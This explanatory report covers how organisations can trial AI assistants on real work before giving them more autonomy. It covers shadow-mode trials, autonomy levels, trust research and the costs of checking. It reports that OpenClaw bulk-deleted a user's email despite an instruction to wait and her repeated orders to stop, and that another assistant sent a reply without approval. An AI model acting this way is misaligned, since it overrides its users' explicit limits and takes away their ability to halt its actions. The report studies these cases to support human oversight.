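# Trying out AI assistants on real work before giving them more autonomy

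## Why a trial on real work comes before autonomy

An AI assistant reads a person's or an organisation's messages, files and calendar, then either proposes what to do about them or does it. It is built on a large language model, which is software that has learned to produce text from a large amount of existing text. Users have to decide how much of the assistant's work to keep checking, and a trial on real work lets them base that decision on evidence. In a trial, the assistant handles the same messages it would handle in regular use, people compare its results with their own, and they let it act alone only if the results are good enough. Many users instead stop checking its work after seeing it do well on something easier.

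Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, works on getting AI systems to do what people intend. For weeks she had used OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs an AI assistant on its owner's computer, on what she called a "toy inbox", and it had behaved well. In February 2026 she connected it to her real inbox, asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". It began deleting mail in bulk. Willison (2026) reproduced her posts on his weblog and described her screenshot, in which she asks the program at 6:00 in the evening what it is doing and orders it to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03, while the delete commands keep coming. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

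According to Yue, the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which lost her instruction to wait. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a long session eventually fills it. OpenClaw then compacts the conversation by replacing the older part with a summary and keeping the most recent messages word for word. The full conversation stays on disk, but the model now works from the summary. *Compaction*, a page of OpenClaw's documentation, describes the process as it stood in November 2026, nine months after the incident. With a window of a million tokens (the word fragments in which models measure text), compaction starts at 750,000. The request that produces the summary can hold at most 160,000 characters of the conversation, and when the history is longer than that, the user's own older messages get a quarter of the space.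 The November version takes steps to carry the user's current request into the summary, though its developers acknowledge that older details and pending requests can still drop out. An instruction that the user gives only once, early in a long session, is therefore at risk. If Yue is right, the toy inbox had never filled the window, so weeks of good behaviour there did not test the program under the condition in which it failed.

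The whole account rests on Yue's posts. Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report, presents compaction as her belief about what happened. Yue also wrote that she had earlier deleted every line she could find in the program's instruction files telling it to "be proactive", and that she might have missed one. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her saying she had not figured that part out. According to Gizmodo's *Meta Exec Learns the Hard Way*, the program later generated an apology stating that it remembered the rule and had violated it. That seems inconsistent with the instruction having been lost, although what a model writes afterwards about its own conduct is weak evidence of the cause.

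Press counts of the lost messages differ too. TechBriefly (2026) reports more than 200. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an AI incident database entry with an AI-generated summary, reports "hundreds". Gizmodo and Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, both report the entire inbox. "Entire" is probably too strong, since a note beside one of the commands in the screenshot limits the deletion to mail from before 15 February that was not on a list of messages to keep. Yue wrote that "real inboxes hit different" and attributed the loss to overconfidence after those weeks on the toy inbox.

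### What assistants now do, and when they act

Installing OpenClaw took some technical skill, but by the autumn of 2026 people could use AI agents without any. Meta's assistant app, Muse, had passed five million downloads, according to Hindustan Times' *AI agents are offering to run your life. Should you let them?*, a column by Nicole Nguyen of the Wall Street Journal. In September, OpenAI launched Dots, agents that run continuously on their own cloud computers, connect to more than 4,000 apps and take instructions through the office chat programs Slack and Microsoft Teams. OpenAI said at the launch that Codex and ChatGPT Work, its tools for programming and office tasks, together had more than 35 million weekly users, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI takes on Meta with always-on Dots agent in enterprise AI push*. Anthropic followed in October with Claude Duet, which goes through its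 user's email and calendar each morning, ranks what needs attention and drafts replies. Anthropic concedes that Duet can misjudge urgency. CNA's *Anthropic unveils Claude Duet AI agent app* mentions this only in its last line, though it matters to anyone planning to stop reading their own inbox.

Vendors usually call these products agents, to set them apart from chatbots. Bhatia (2026), in *I've been using an AI agent for a month*, writes that a chatbot answers, while an agent carries out the task. For someone deciding what to check, the useful distinction is between suggesting and acting. If an assistant only suggests a wrong reply, someone has to take the time to notice and discard it, but if it sends the reply, the mistake has already reached a customer. Until recently, anyone who wanted to use a chatbot's draft had to copy it into the mail program and press send themselves, and was likely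 to read it on the way.

A permission setting now determines what an assistant can do without a person's approval. Cloudflare's Agentic Inbox, an open-source mail program, shows how weak that limit can be. Clubic's *Cette IA répond presque à vos mails à votre place* explains that the built-in assistant drafts a reply to each new message but cannot send it, while outside assistants connected to the same inbox can send directly, and the server does not always require a person's approval. Once connected to Gmail, Claude can label, archive, forward and send email, and the user chooses whether it must ask first, according to Vătu's *How to let Claude send emails for you* (2026). Owners of a Dot can sort its possible actions into those it may take alone, those that need approval and those that are completely blocked, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s Dots are always-on agents* (2026). Muse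 holds an outgoing message until the user approves it, and the user can give that approval once, for the length of a task, for a set period or permanently. A Japanese guide to the app, @IT's *【試してわ分かった】「AIエージェント」とは何か？*, cautions that after a user chooses "always allow", messages may go out with no further check, and recommends that a person read every email sent in a company's name.

None of these menus helps anyone decide when "always allow" is a reasonable choice. They also sometimes fail to restrain the assistant. Bhatia was still working out a reply to a company's press officer when Instinct, the assistant he was testing, sent it without his explicit approval.

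### Why a good demonstration settles so little

A hypothetical company receives 1,000 support messages a week, 50 of them urgent. Its AI assistant sorts the messages by urgency and drafts replies. A salesman shows the managers the assistant sorting twenty messages without a mistake. He also gives them its benchmark score, the share of a fixed set of test tasks that it gets right. The managers want to know whether their staff can stop checking its work.

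The salesman picked the twenty messages in the demonstration. Real customers bury the urgent fact in the third paragraph, forward long threads with no explanation, and describe a total outage as a small question. A benchmark gives every system the same tasks, which makes it good for comparing systems but much less good for predicting how one of them will handle one company's mail. Picking the twenty messages at random would help less than it seems. One message in twenty is urgent in this inbox, so a random twenty would contain one urgent message on average, and more than a third of such samples would contain none. The assistant could easily handle all twenty correctly without being tested on an urgent message, which is what the managers care about most.

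A fault that affects one message in 500 would not appear in about 96 of every 100 demonstrations of that size, but would turn up twice a week in the real inbox. Yue's case is worse, because the size of the inbox itself seems to have caused the fault. Errors also accumulate when a job has several steps. Shyamal Anadkat, a former applied AI engineer at OpenAI, told Goldman that a system with 95 per cent accuracy on single steps "becomes chaotic over a 20-step autonomous workflow". If the errors are independent and any one of them spoils the result, the chance of a clean run is 0.95^20, or about 36 per cent. His figure is an illustration, not a measurement of any product, and in real workflows mistakes are sometimes caught along the way. Still, managers can learn rather little from a demonstration of one step about how an assistant will handle the whole chain from reading a complaint to sending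 a refund.

A benchmark score usually counts every error the same. In the support inbox, marking a newsletter as urgent wastes a few seconds, while leaving an outage report until Monday may lose a customer. In other jobs, false alarms and missed problems are both serious. Avinash Vootkuri, a data scientist at a large retailer, described to Goldman a security system whose mistakes either shut out legitimate customers or let an attacker into the network. It can therefore make sense to give two assistants with the same score very different amounts of autonomy, depending on which mistakes they make.

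Even a good run on real work may be too short to reveal a fault. James Frakes, who sells vacant land in Los Angeles, had Muse answer enquiries on Facebook Marketplace. He let it follow up without his approval when buyers stopped replying, and told it to flag any offers or negotiations. It did fine for a couple of days, then overnight sent a dozen buyers the message "$1", about parcels that typically sell for $20,000 to $100,000. In Nguyen's column in the Hindustan Times, a Meta spokeswoman described a similar case as a "display error" that put incorrect characters into outgoing messages, and said the company had resolved it. If that is also what happened to Frakes, the fault arose after the model wrote the messages, and a benchmark of the model would not have caught it. The faulty messages were also follow-ups, which Frakes had stopped approving.

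A demonstration is still worth watching because it takes little effort and can rule out an assistant without a trial. Some jobs hardly need more than that. Yoav Shoham, a co-founder of AI21 Labs, gave Goldman the example of an agent that reads 10,000 websites overnight and brings back interesting tidbits, where a bad tidbit does almost no harm. Bret Greenstein of the consulting firm West Monroe would let an assistant scan LinkedIn messages while he slept, but he was not sure he would let one answer customer feedback. The support inbox is closer to the second job. These are practitioners' judgements that nobody has tested here, but both suggest that the amount of evidence needed depends on how much harm a mistake could do.

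### Levels of autonomy and the silent trial

An autonomy level is how much an assistant may do without a person's approval. Four are enough for the support inbox:

| Autonomy level | What the assistant does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | Sorts each message and drafts a reply, but only into a log that the support staff do not see | Handle every message as before |
| Approve-each | Shows staff its sorting and its draft | Approve, change or reject each one before it takes effect |
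| Spot-checked | Acts alone on most messages and holds back a selection | Check the selection before it takes effect |
| Audited afterwards | Acts alone on every message | Check a random selection of the finished work |

Yue's assistant was supposed to be at approve-each, but that level was set only by a sentence in a conversation, which by her account was lost in compaction. After his own mishap, Bhatia told Instinct always to ask for permission, which is the same kind of safeguard. It is much safer to set the level in the account's permissions, where compaction can't remove it. OpenAI does this for Dots' background research. The connections are read-only, so the tools cannot send messages or change anything in an app, as Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* reports.

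Read-only access also makes a silent trial safe. In a silent trial, which engineers also call shadow mode, the assistant runs on live work, and its output is recorded but neither shown to staff nor acted on. This tests the assistant on real customer requests, at their real volume and at difficult times such as Monday mornings, without letting it do any damage. If Yue's assistant had spent its first week on her real inbox this way, the lost instruction would probably have shown up as a series of failed delete commands in a log, with the mail still in place. The log also lets the company count how many urgent messages the assistant caught and how many it missed, instead of relying on an impression that things are going well.

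Most people who trust an assistant rely on an impression rather than a record of its performance. Siegler (2026), in *Blame My AI Agent*, describes a typical informal trial. At first he did not trust his assistants to pick out the emails that mattered, so he kept checking the inbox himself. A few months later he was comfortable giving up control. He may well be right to trust them, but he gives no count of the emails they missed, and now that he has stopped looking, he will learn of a missed email only if its sender complains. He still rejects every draft they write because he wants to know what goes out in his name, and he says the quality of the drafts is not the reason. In effect, he gives the same assistants more autonomy in sorting email than in writing it, which is sensible because good sorting may be little evidence of good writing.

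He and the invented managers both want calibrated trust, meaning reliance that matches how well the system performs the job. Breeanna Whitehead, who builds AI systems for executives, told Goldman that most people either over-trust agents and end up cleaning up after them, or check every output and wonder why the agents make more work. Yue made the first mistake. The second is harder to spot, because a support team that rereads every line from an assistant that is nearly always right loses hours each week without anything going wrong. The managers can learn which mistake they are making only from a record of the assistant's work on their team's own mail. In the invented inbox, the assistant therefore starts at the silent level for both sorting and drafting, and the staff go on answering all 1,000 messages themselves.

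## What exactly is being trusted: one system doing one job

The silent trial of the support inbox will produce two records, one of how the assistant sorts messages by urgency and one of the replies it drafts. Before the trial starts, the managers should write down what each record covers. Otherwise, after a month, they may disagree about whether the results apply to refund requests or still count if someone has rewritten the assistant's instructions.

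A job is one kind of task on one stream of work, with stated permissions and a stated kind of possible error. A system configuration is the model version together with its instructions, tools, memory and permissions. Both definitions include permissions because an assistant that is given permission to send email can make mistakes it could not make before, even if nothing else changes.

### A job statement for the support inbox

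| | Sorting | Drafting |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Mark each message urgent or not urgent | Write a reply that a member of staff could send |
| Stream of work | Every message to the support inbox: 1,000 a week, 50 of them urgent | The same messages |
| What counts as right | A message is urgent if waiting until the next working day could seriously harm the customer, as with an outage, lost data or a security problem | The reply answers the customer's question and is correct about the company's products and policies |
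| Worst mistake | Leaving an urgent message unflagged | Giving false information, or promising something the company will not do |
| Lesser mistake | Flagging a message that could have waited | Writing a draft that staff have to replace |
| Permissions | Read the inbox, write to the trial log | Read the inbox and the help pages, write to the trial log |
| Outside the job | Forwarding, closing or deleting messages | Sending replies, granting refunds, changing accounts |
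| Starting level | Silent | Silent |

Both jobs use the same configuration: version 2.1 of the vendor's model, the fourth version of the company's instructions, read-only access to the inbox and the help pages, and no memory between messages. The managers record this too, with the date. If any of it changes, the old results may no longer apply, so a model update calls for some retesting.

The rows on mistakes take the longest to fill in. Two managers can agree that the assistant should "sort the mail" and then find that one worries about missed outages and the other about staff chasing false alarms. It is better to have that argument before the results are in, because afterwards each will know which definition of a mistake makes the assistant look good.

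Software teams have begun to write similar documents for programming agents. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (Díaz, Gayoso and colleagues, 2026) treats a written, version-controlled specification as the contract between people and agents. It adopts practitioners' definition of an agent as a model plus its "harness", meaning everything built around the model, which is close to what a system configuration covers in this report. The researchers argue that when a developer's intentions exist only in a chat with the assistant, nobody else can check the work against them, and whoever takes over has to guess what they were. The argument is based mostly on practitioners' reports, and they present it as a first step that still needs testing. Even so, the point about successors applies to a support team, because the manager who ran the trial may have left by the time somebody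 asks what it covered.

### The case for trusting one job at a time

The managers have already taken a side in a dispute by keeping two records instead of a single one for the assistant as a whole. A single record would be like the general opinion people form of a colleague and rely on when new work comes up.

The vocabulary for the narrower view comes largely from research on autopilots, ships' navigation systems and factory controls. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviewed that research and described several ways a person's trust can fail to match a machine's capability. Trust can be poorly calibrated, as Yue's was after her weeks with the toy inbox. It can also have poor resolution, meaning that it barely changes with large differences in capability, as when a manager trusts an assistant that is right 70 per cent of the time about as much as one that is right 99 per cent of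 the time. Functional specificity is how far trust depends on particular functions of the system instead of the system as a whole, and temporal specificity is how far it changes as capability changes from one moment or situation to the next.

A manager's trust can be well calibrated on average and still mislead him. If the assistant sorts very well but drafts badly, and he thinks of it as "pretty good", he may be right overall, but he will check its sorting more than he needs to and its drafts less than he should. Temporal specificity also matters if the assistant copes well on a quiet Wednesday but badly on a Monday morning, when the weekend's mail arrives at once.

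People can keep their trust this specific, at least in a laboratory. In experiments that Lee and See review, a fault in one automatic controller lowered operators' trust in it but not in similar controllers that worked independently. Other researchers have found or proposed that a fault in one system lowers trust in others too. *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez et al., 2022) contrasts a driver who stops trusting only the cruise control after it fails (component-specific trust) with one who also stops trusting the car's other automated systems (system-wide trust). *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* draws on a theory that people who work with several automated aids treat them as one entity, so an unreliable aid lowers trust in the others. An assistant that sorts and drafts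 under one name, in one window, seems likely to encourage system-wide trust.

Medicine has a formal procedure for trusting people with specific tasks. In 2005 the Dutch medical educator Olle ten Cate proposed that supervisors should decide which "entrustable professional activities" a trainee may carry out, and under how much supervision, instead of declaring the trainee competent in general. The usual scale starts with watching, then moves to acting with a supervisor in the room, acting with one on call, acting unsupervised, and finally supervising others. A junior doctor might admit routine patients alone at night but still need a supervisor beside her for a spinal tap, because her supervisors have seen her admit many patients and do only two spinal taps.

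Larsen and Moghaddam (2026), in *The Agentic Company OS*, apply the same idea to AI agents in companies. They write that "Trust attaches to skills, not to agents", and give the example of a sales agent that qualifies leads with full autonomy but, on the same call, may only draft contract terms that nobody acts on. Their four levels correspond closely to the four used here. They would store each skill's level in a file that the agent can read but not alter, and have ordinary software outside the language model check the level whenever the agent tries to act. Legal commitments, hiring decisions and refunds above a threshold would stay under human control however well the agent did elsewhere. This is a position paper and reports no test of the scheme. Apart from an automatic downgrade after a severe failure, it also does not specify how results should change a skill's level, so a company that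 adopted the scheme would still need a trial to decide each skill's level.

### How much performance differs between jobs

Separate records for each job are worth keeping because an assistant can do much better at some jobs than at others. The largest body of evidence on this comes from programming, where agents propose changes to a project's code, called pull requests, and the people who maintain the project merge or reject them. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) analysed 7,156 pull requests that five agents had submitted to public projects up to the summer of 2025. The agents have changed a good deal since then, so the merge rates are out of date, and the differences between tasks matter more here. Maintainers merged 84.0 per cent of routine chores, 82.1 per cent of documentation changes, 66.1 per cent of new features and 55.4 per cent of attempts to make a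 program run faster. For one agent, OpenAI's Codex, the rate ranged from 59.6 per cent for writing tests to 88.6 per cent for chores.

Someone relying on an overall score could also choose the wrong agent for a job. Maintainers merged 77.9 per cent of all Codex's requests and 61.6 per cent of those from Devin, an agent made by Cognition AI, yet on requests involving tests Devin led by 64.7 per cent to 59.6. That reversal may be chance. Pinna and colleagues tested 64 differences, and this was not among the six that remained significant after they corrected for making so many comparisons. Five of those six concerned bug fixes, where Codex reached 83.0 per cent and Devin 45.6. This 37-point gap between two agents on one job is wider than the 29-point gap between the best and worst kinds of task overall, which is a reason to record which system was used as carefully as which job it did.

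The stream of work matters too, even for the same kind of task. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of performance fixes by coding agents, reports that maintainers accepted 57 per cent of 1,105 fixes. In two projects where Codex wrote all the fixes studied, maintainers accepted 54 per cent of 80 fixes in the first and 95 per cent of 41 in the second. A company that knew only that Codex was "good at performance fixes" would have had a poor idea of what to expect in the first project.

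Some of this variation comes from the people who judge the work. Pinna and colleagues point out that maintainers may read documentation less strictly than code. In *Merged, Not Measured*, the people who operated the agents merged 306 of the fixes themselves. They merged 209 of these within an hour, nearly always without comment. The results also depend on which requests a study includes. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) also ranks documentation and maintenance above features and bug fixes, but it puts Codex above 80 per cent on features, while Codex reaches at most 72.6 per cent in Pinna and colleagues' data. The difference may be because Pinna and colleagues counted only requests that someone other than the creator had reviewed or commented on.

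Rejections are just as hard to interpret. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that most had to do with the project, for instance because another developer had already made the change, rather than with a flaw in the agent's code. But *Merged, Not Measured* reran rejected performance fixes and found that most of the claimed improvements did not appear. So a rejection may mean different things for different kinds of task, and some of the variation in acceptance rates surely doesn't reflect differences in ability.

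There is also evidence against always splitting jobs by type. *On the Adoption of AI Coding Agents in Open-source Android and iOS Development* (2026) found that acceptance varied clearly by category on Android, where maintainers accepted every translation change and 75 per cent of bug fixes, but was largely uniform on iOS. A support team would have to check its own results to know whether its assistant sorts billing and technical questions equally well. If it does, the team could treat them as one job.

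### What people infer from what they have seen

Users can't test everything, so they have to generalise from what they have seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how people do this. They asked participants how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how a model had answered a different question, and asked whether they wanted to change their estimate. The 18,972 responses covered questions from 79 kinds of test task, including law, mathematics and puzzles.

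For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. When they did, the changes followed fairly consistent patterns, and the researchers could train a small language model to predict them. It predicted that people would revise their view of another question 46 per cent of the time after seeing a wrong answer and 32 per cent of the time after seeing a right one. Some of people's inferences were reasonable but false. People who saw a model calculate an economic quantity correctly became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but it then got the arithmetic wrong. In another pair, two almost identically worded questions asked what positions players on a football team held after some of them had swapped, and the model answered only one correctly.

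This can make a more capable system do worse in practice. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that can both do arithmetic. The first can do nothing else, and its user gives it only arithmetic. The second can also do multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. Its user sees it solve the multivariable problems, assumes it can solve the single-variable ones, and gives it all three kinds of problem. The second model can do everything the first can and more, but it makes more mistakes because its user also gives it single-variable calculus.

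To see whether real models had this problem, the researchers scored how well people's predicted confidence matched each model's answers. A right answer earns *b* points and a wrong one earns α(1 − *b*), where *b* is the confidence that the answer will be right and α is how much worse it is to trust a wrong answer than to pass up a right one. They divided the total by the highest possible score. For a given α, a person should use the model only when *b* is at least α/(1 + α), which is 50 per cent when α = 1 and 99 per cent when α = 99. GPT-4 had the best score of eight models at the 50 per cent threshold (0.569) but the worst at 99 per cent (0.379), where Alpaca, a much weaker model, had the best (0.392).

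Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can induce false confidence. The ranking is weak evidence for this, since only 0.013 separates the best score from the worst and they estimated the scores from 500 sampled pairs of questions. The range that all eight models' scores fall in, 0.379 to 0.392, seems more informative. With α at 99, wrong answers dominate the score, so scores in this range mean that people's predicted confidence in the answers that turned out wrong was a little over 60 per cent. People were not very good at predicting where any of these models would fail.

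The models date from 2023 and earlier, and people have had much more practice with AI since, so they may generalise better now, as the researchers expected might happen. Later work suggests why practice might not be enough. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) cites an experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux in which people applied human ideas of difficulty to a language model, although those ideas did not fit it. It also cites the phrase "jagged technological frontier", which Dell'Acqua and colleagues coined to describe how GPT-4 did well at some tasks and badly at others that looked similar. A manager who has spent twenty years with human colleagues has learned that someone who can write a tactful reply to an angry customer can also tell that the customer's website is down, but that may not be true of an AI model.

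### What may carry over all the same

A job can be defined too narrowly. Suppose the managers split the support inbox by language, product and type of complaint, with five of each. That would make 125 jobs. If the inbox gets 1,000 messages a week, 50 of them urgent, each job would average eight messages a week and one urgent message every two and a half weeks. After a year's trial, the managers would still know very little about any single job. Meanwhile, the staff would be doing all the work by hand, which wastes their time if the assistant is good. A sensible job is wide enough to provide plenty of cases and narrow enough that its mistakes have similar causes and consequences. The managers can start with one sorting job, tag each message by language and product, and split the job later if the results for one group look different.

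Some qualities also seem to belong to the assistant and not to the task. An assistant that stays within its permissions, admits when it lacks information and stops when told to is useful in any job, and months of sorting should reveal something about these habits. Lee and See describe a basis for trust they call process, where people trust the agent itself because of general qualities they infer from its behaviour. Similarly, when medical supervisors decide whether to entrust a procedure to a trainee, they also consider whether she is honest and knows when to ask for help.

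The inference is less certain for AI. A person who respects limits usually has some idea of why they exist and brings that understanding to the next job. An assistant's restraint might come from its training, in which case it could well carry over, or from one line in the instructions for the old job, in which case it will not. The pull-request studies don't help here, because they count merged code, not how often the assistant respected limits. Until someone has tested the assistant's restraint on several jobs, the managers would do better to enforce the limits through permissions, so that they rely less on that restraint.

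Good and bad records should not transfer equally where breaches are concerned, because one serious breach can be much stronger evidence than a long clean record. Suppose a careful assistant oversteps its permissions once in 100,000 tasks and a careless one does so once in 1,000. The careless one would complete 200 tasks without a breach about 82 per cent of the time, so a clean record of that length hardly distinguishes the two. It would take about 3,000 clean tasks to bring that figure down to 5 per cent. But a breach on the very next task is 100 times as likely from the careless assistant as from the careful one.

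How widely to reduce trust after a failure depends on its cause. If Yue's assistant deleted her mail because it lost an instruction in a long session, every other job that relies on an early instruction in a long session is at risk. If Muse sent land buyers a garbled price because of a fault in the software that sends messages, that is a reason to stop all automatic sending but hardly a reason to distrust the assistant's sorting. And if a support assistant promises a refund because its drafting instructions contain an out-of-date policy, the managers can correct the policy and leave the sorting alone. Until they know the cause, it is sensible to reduce the assistant's autonomy on every job that shares the configuration, since a week of extra checking is a small burden compared with a second breach.

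Ordinary mistakes should not be treated this way. Wooden replies are little evidence of whether the assistant can recognise an outage. Yet people seem to overweight failures. Vafa and colleagues' respondents revised their views more readily after a wrong answer, and in the studies that Lee and See reviewed, people tended to base their trust in an automated system on its worst behaviour. A company that lets every clumsy sentence count against the assistant's sorting will reread mail that it could safely have left alone. Larsen and Moghaddam use a lopsided rule in the procedure for changing levels, where it does less harm. Software may lower a skill's level after a severe failure, but only a person may raise it.

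### Giving an old record part of its weight

Sometimes the managers have a long record on one job and a short one on a similar job. Suppose the same assistant also forwards mail from a billing mailbox elsewhere in the company, and has sent 190 of 200 messages to the right department. The company then tries it on a mailbox for suppliers, where it gets 24 of 30 right. How good is it at the new job?

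One answer is to add the old cases to the new ones after multiplying them by a weight *w* between 0 and 1:

estimated accuracy = (190*w* + 24) / (200*w* + 30)

| Weight on the old record | Calculation | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full (*w* = 1) | 214 of 230 | 93% |
| One-tenth (*w* = 0.1) | 43 of 50 | 86% |
| None (*w* = 0) | 24 of 30 | 80% |

If the company required 90 per cent, the assistant would pass with full weight and fail with the other two. Since the choice of weight determines whether the assistant passes, the managers need a reason for it, and they need to choose before they see the 24 out of 30.

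The best basis for choosing the weight would be a record of how much the assistant's accuracy usually differs from one job to another. The less it differs, the more an old record is worth. Under a standard statistical approximation, counting the 200 old cases as 20, a weight of one-tenth, is about right if accuracy on two such jobs typically differs by four or five percentage points. If jobs differ as much as Codex's acceptance rates in Pinna and colleagues' data, which ranged over 29 points, the 200 old cases are worth only a handful of new ones. That estimate is probably too pessimistic here, because acceptance rates are a rough stand-in for accuracy and forwarding two kinds of mail is probably more alike than writing tests and doing chores. Still, it suggests that a weight of one-tenth is not too low.

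Without such a record, the managers have to argue from the two job statements. Giving the old job's record a weight well above zero is easier to defend if the configuration is the same, the messages are similar, and a mistake means the same thing in both jobs. If the old job had few cases of the kind that matters most in the new one, its record, however long, should count for nothing on those cases.

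The new results can also show that a weight was too high. If the assistant were really 95 per cent accurate on suppliers' mail, it would make six or more mistakes in 30 only about once in 300 trials. That makes full weight very hard to defend, because it assumes that the two jobs are equally easy for the assistant. The 80 per cent figure is uncertain after only 30 cases, and adding cases would help more than arguing further about the weight. After 300 new cases with the same success rate, the estimate would be 80 per cent with no weight, 81 with a weight of one-tenth and still 86 with full weight.

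The company can use the assistant's old record to choose what to test next, even if none of the old cases count towards the pass mark for the new job. An assistant that forwards billing mail well is a better candidate for forwarding suppliers' mail than for negotiating with suppliers.

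## Setting the levels of autonomy and the pass mark in advance

Before the silent trial of the support inbox begins, the managers need to decide which levels of autonomy will follow it and what result would justify each move up. They can borrow the levels from earlier schemes, but the result they require depends on how much mistakes would harm their company.

### The origin of autonomy levels

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people remotely control undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. According to *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, they proposed a scale of levels of automation because many people at the time thought of a system as either automated or not.

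*Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019) reproduces a later, ten-level adaptation of Sheridan and Verplank's scale. At the lowest level, the computer gives no help. Further up, it lists the options, carries out a suggestion if a person approves it, or gives the person a limited time to veto it. Near the top, it acts first and then tells the person, tells them only if asked, or tells them only if it decides to. At the tenth level, it ignores the person. Sheridan and Verplank never intended the scale as guidance for designers. In 2000, Sheridan remarked that people had taken the levels "more seriously than were expected" (quoted in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, 2020).

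In the same year, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system can be highly automated in one function and hardly at all in another. Even at the silent level, the support assistant reads every message, judges its urgency and composes a reply without help, but it is not allowed to act on the result.

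*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* objects to a single scale because such a scale treats more automation as less human control. It proposes measuring the two separately and aiming for a high level of both. In the support inbox, the assistant could send replies by itself after a ten-minute delay, during which staff could press a button to stop a bad one. The button is little use if nobody checks the queue during the delay, so the description of a level has to include what people actually do.

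### Choosing the steps

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels, each named after the user's role. An operator directs the work, and the agent helps on request. A collaborator shares planning and tasks with the agent and can take over its work. A consultant gives advice and preferences while the agent leads. An approver steps in only when the agent is stuck or needs consent for a consequential action, and an observer can only read the logs or switch the agent off. In the paper's running example, an agent writing a report on the economic effects of generative AI might ask a consultant what the report should be like, but it asks an approver only to confirm a format it has already picked.

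Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy separately from its capability. They can require a very capable agent to ask before every action, or let a weaker one run alone on a simple, narrow task. So the managers don't have to give the support assistant more autonomy just because it scores high on a benchmark.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) has adopted these five levels, but there is no standard scale. Level 3 means that the AI is a collaborator on one scale in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), and that the user is a consultant on another. Names can also mislead, because the "approver" of Feng and colleagues sees far fewer items than staff at the approve-each level, who see all of them.

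The four levels used here resemble Baqar, Naqvi and Khanda's (2025) scheme for releasing software, in *AI-Augmented CI/CD Pipelines*. Their agent first only makes recommendations, then acts with approval, then acts alone within fixed limits, and finally acts alone more broadly, with continuous audit and a kill switch. Whitney and Melville (2025), in *Toward Trusted Onboard Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, describe a similar path for an AI system that controls a small satellite. They ran it without authority to issue commands. Next they plan to have people approve each action it recommends, and later to let it act alone on types of action people have approved in advance.

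A level is worth including if people do something different there and if it produces evidence for the next decision. The company keeps a complete log, so it has no use for separate levels at which the assistant reports "only if asked" and "only if it decides to". All four levels of the support inbox meet both conditions:

| Autonomy level | What a person still does | Evidence it produces | What it can miss |
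|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | Answers every message without seeing the assistant's work | Independent answers to compare with the assistant's on all 1,000 messages a week | Whether staff would use the drafts |
| Approve-each | Reads every suggestion and approves, changes or rejects it | Corrections, rejections and the time each check takes | Errors that reviewers overlook |
| Spot-checked | Checks a selection before it takes effect | The error rate in that selection | Errors in the rest, especially if the selection is not random |
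| Audited afterwards | Checks a random selection of finished work | The error rate in finished work, and what errors really cost | Rare errors outside the selection |

Only the silent level gives the managers an independent human answer for every message. Once staff can see the assistant's answers, they may agree that a message is not urgent just because the assistant marked it that way. The managers also get less evidence as autonomy increases, so they should measure the errors that worry them most before they leave the silent level.

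A job's level of autonomy is also separate from its permissions. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) makes this distinction in a five-level scheme, where an agent may have permission to take part in an action but not to complete it independently. For example, the support assistant might have permission to draft replies about refunds, while only a person may send them.

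### When checking every item stops paying

When the assistant moves from approve-each to spot-checked, staff stop reading every item. Whether that saves time depends on four quantities:

- *p* is the share of items on which the assistant makes the error in question.
- *c* is the cost of checking one item.
- *d* is the catch rate, the share of errors that a reviewer notices.
- *C* is the cost of an error that gets through, beyond the work of correcting it during the check.

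Without a check, errors cost *pC* per item on average. With a check, the cost is *c* plus the errors that the reviewer misses, which is *p*(1 − *d*)*C*. Dropping the check is cheaper when

*pC* < *c* + *p*(1 − *d*)*C*

Subtracting the last term from both sides leaves *pdC* < *c*, so the company should stop checking every item when

*p* < *c* / (*d* × *C*)

For the support inbox, the managers estimate that a check takes one minute and that reviewers catch 80 per cent of errors. They will have to measure that catch rate later. An ordinary mistake in a reply leads to a complaint and a second reply, which take 20 minutes of staff time. A missed urgent message takes 600 minutes to put right.

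| | Ordinary drafting error | Missed urgent message |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 1 / (0.8 × 20) | 1 / (0.8 × 600) |
| Stop checking below | 6.25% | about 0.21% |
| In a week of 1,000 messages | 62 faulty drafts | 2 missed urgent messages |

If 5 per cent of drafts are faulty, the 50 bad replies cause 1,000 minutes of trouble a week. Checking all the drafts takes 1,000 minutes but prevents only 800 minutes of trouble, so the staff would do better to stop checking. At 8 per cent, checking prevents 1,280 minutes of trouble and is worth the time.

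The 0.21 per cent is a share of all 1,000 messages, not of the 50 urgent ones. Checking the assistant's sorting takes 1,000 minutes a week and prevents 480 minutes of trouble for each urgent message the assistant misses. Checking therefore about breaks even if the assistant misses two urgent messages a week. It saves time at three misses, when it prevents 1,440 minutes of trouble, and loses time at one.

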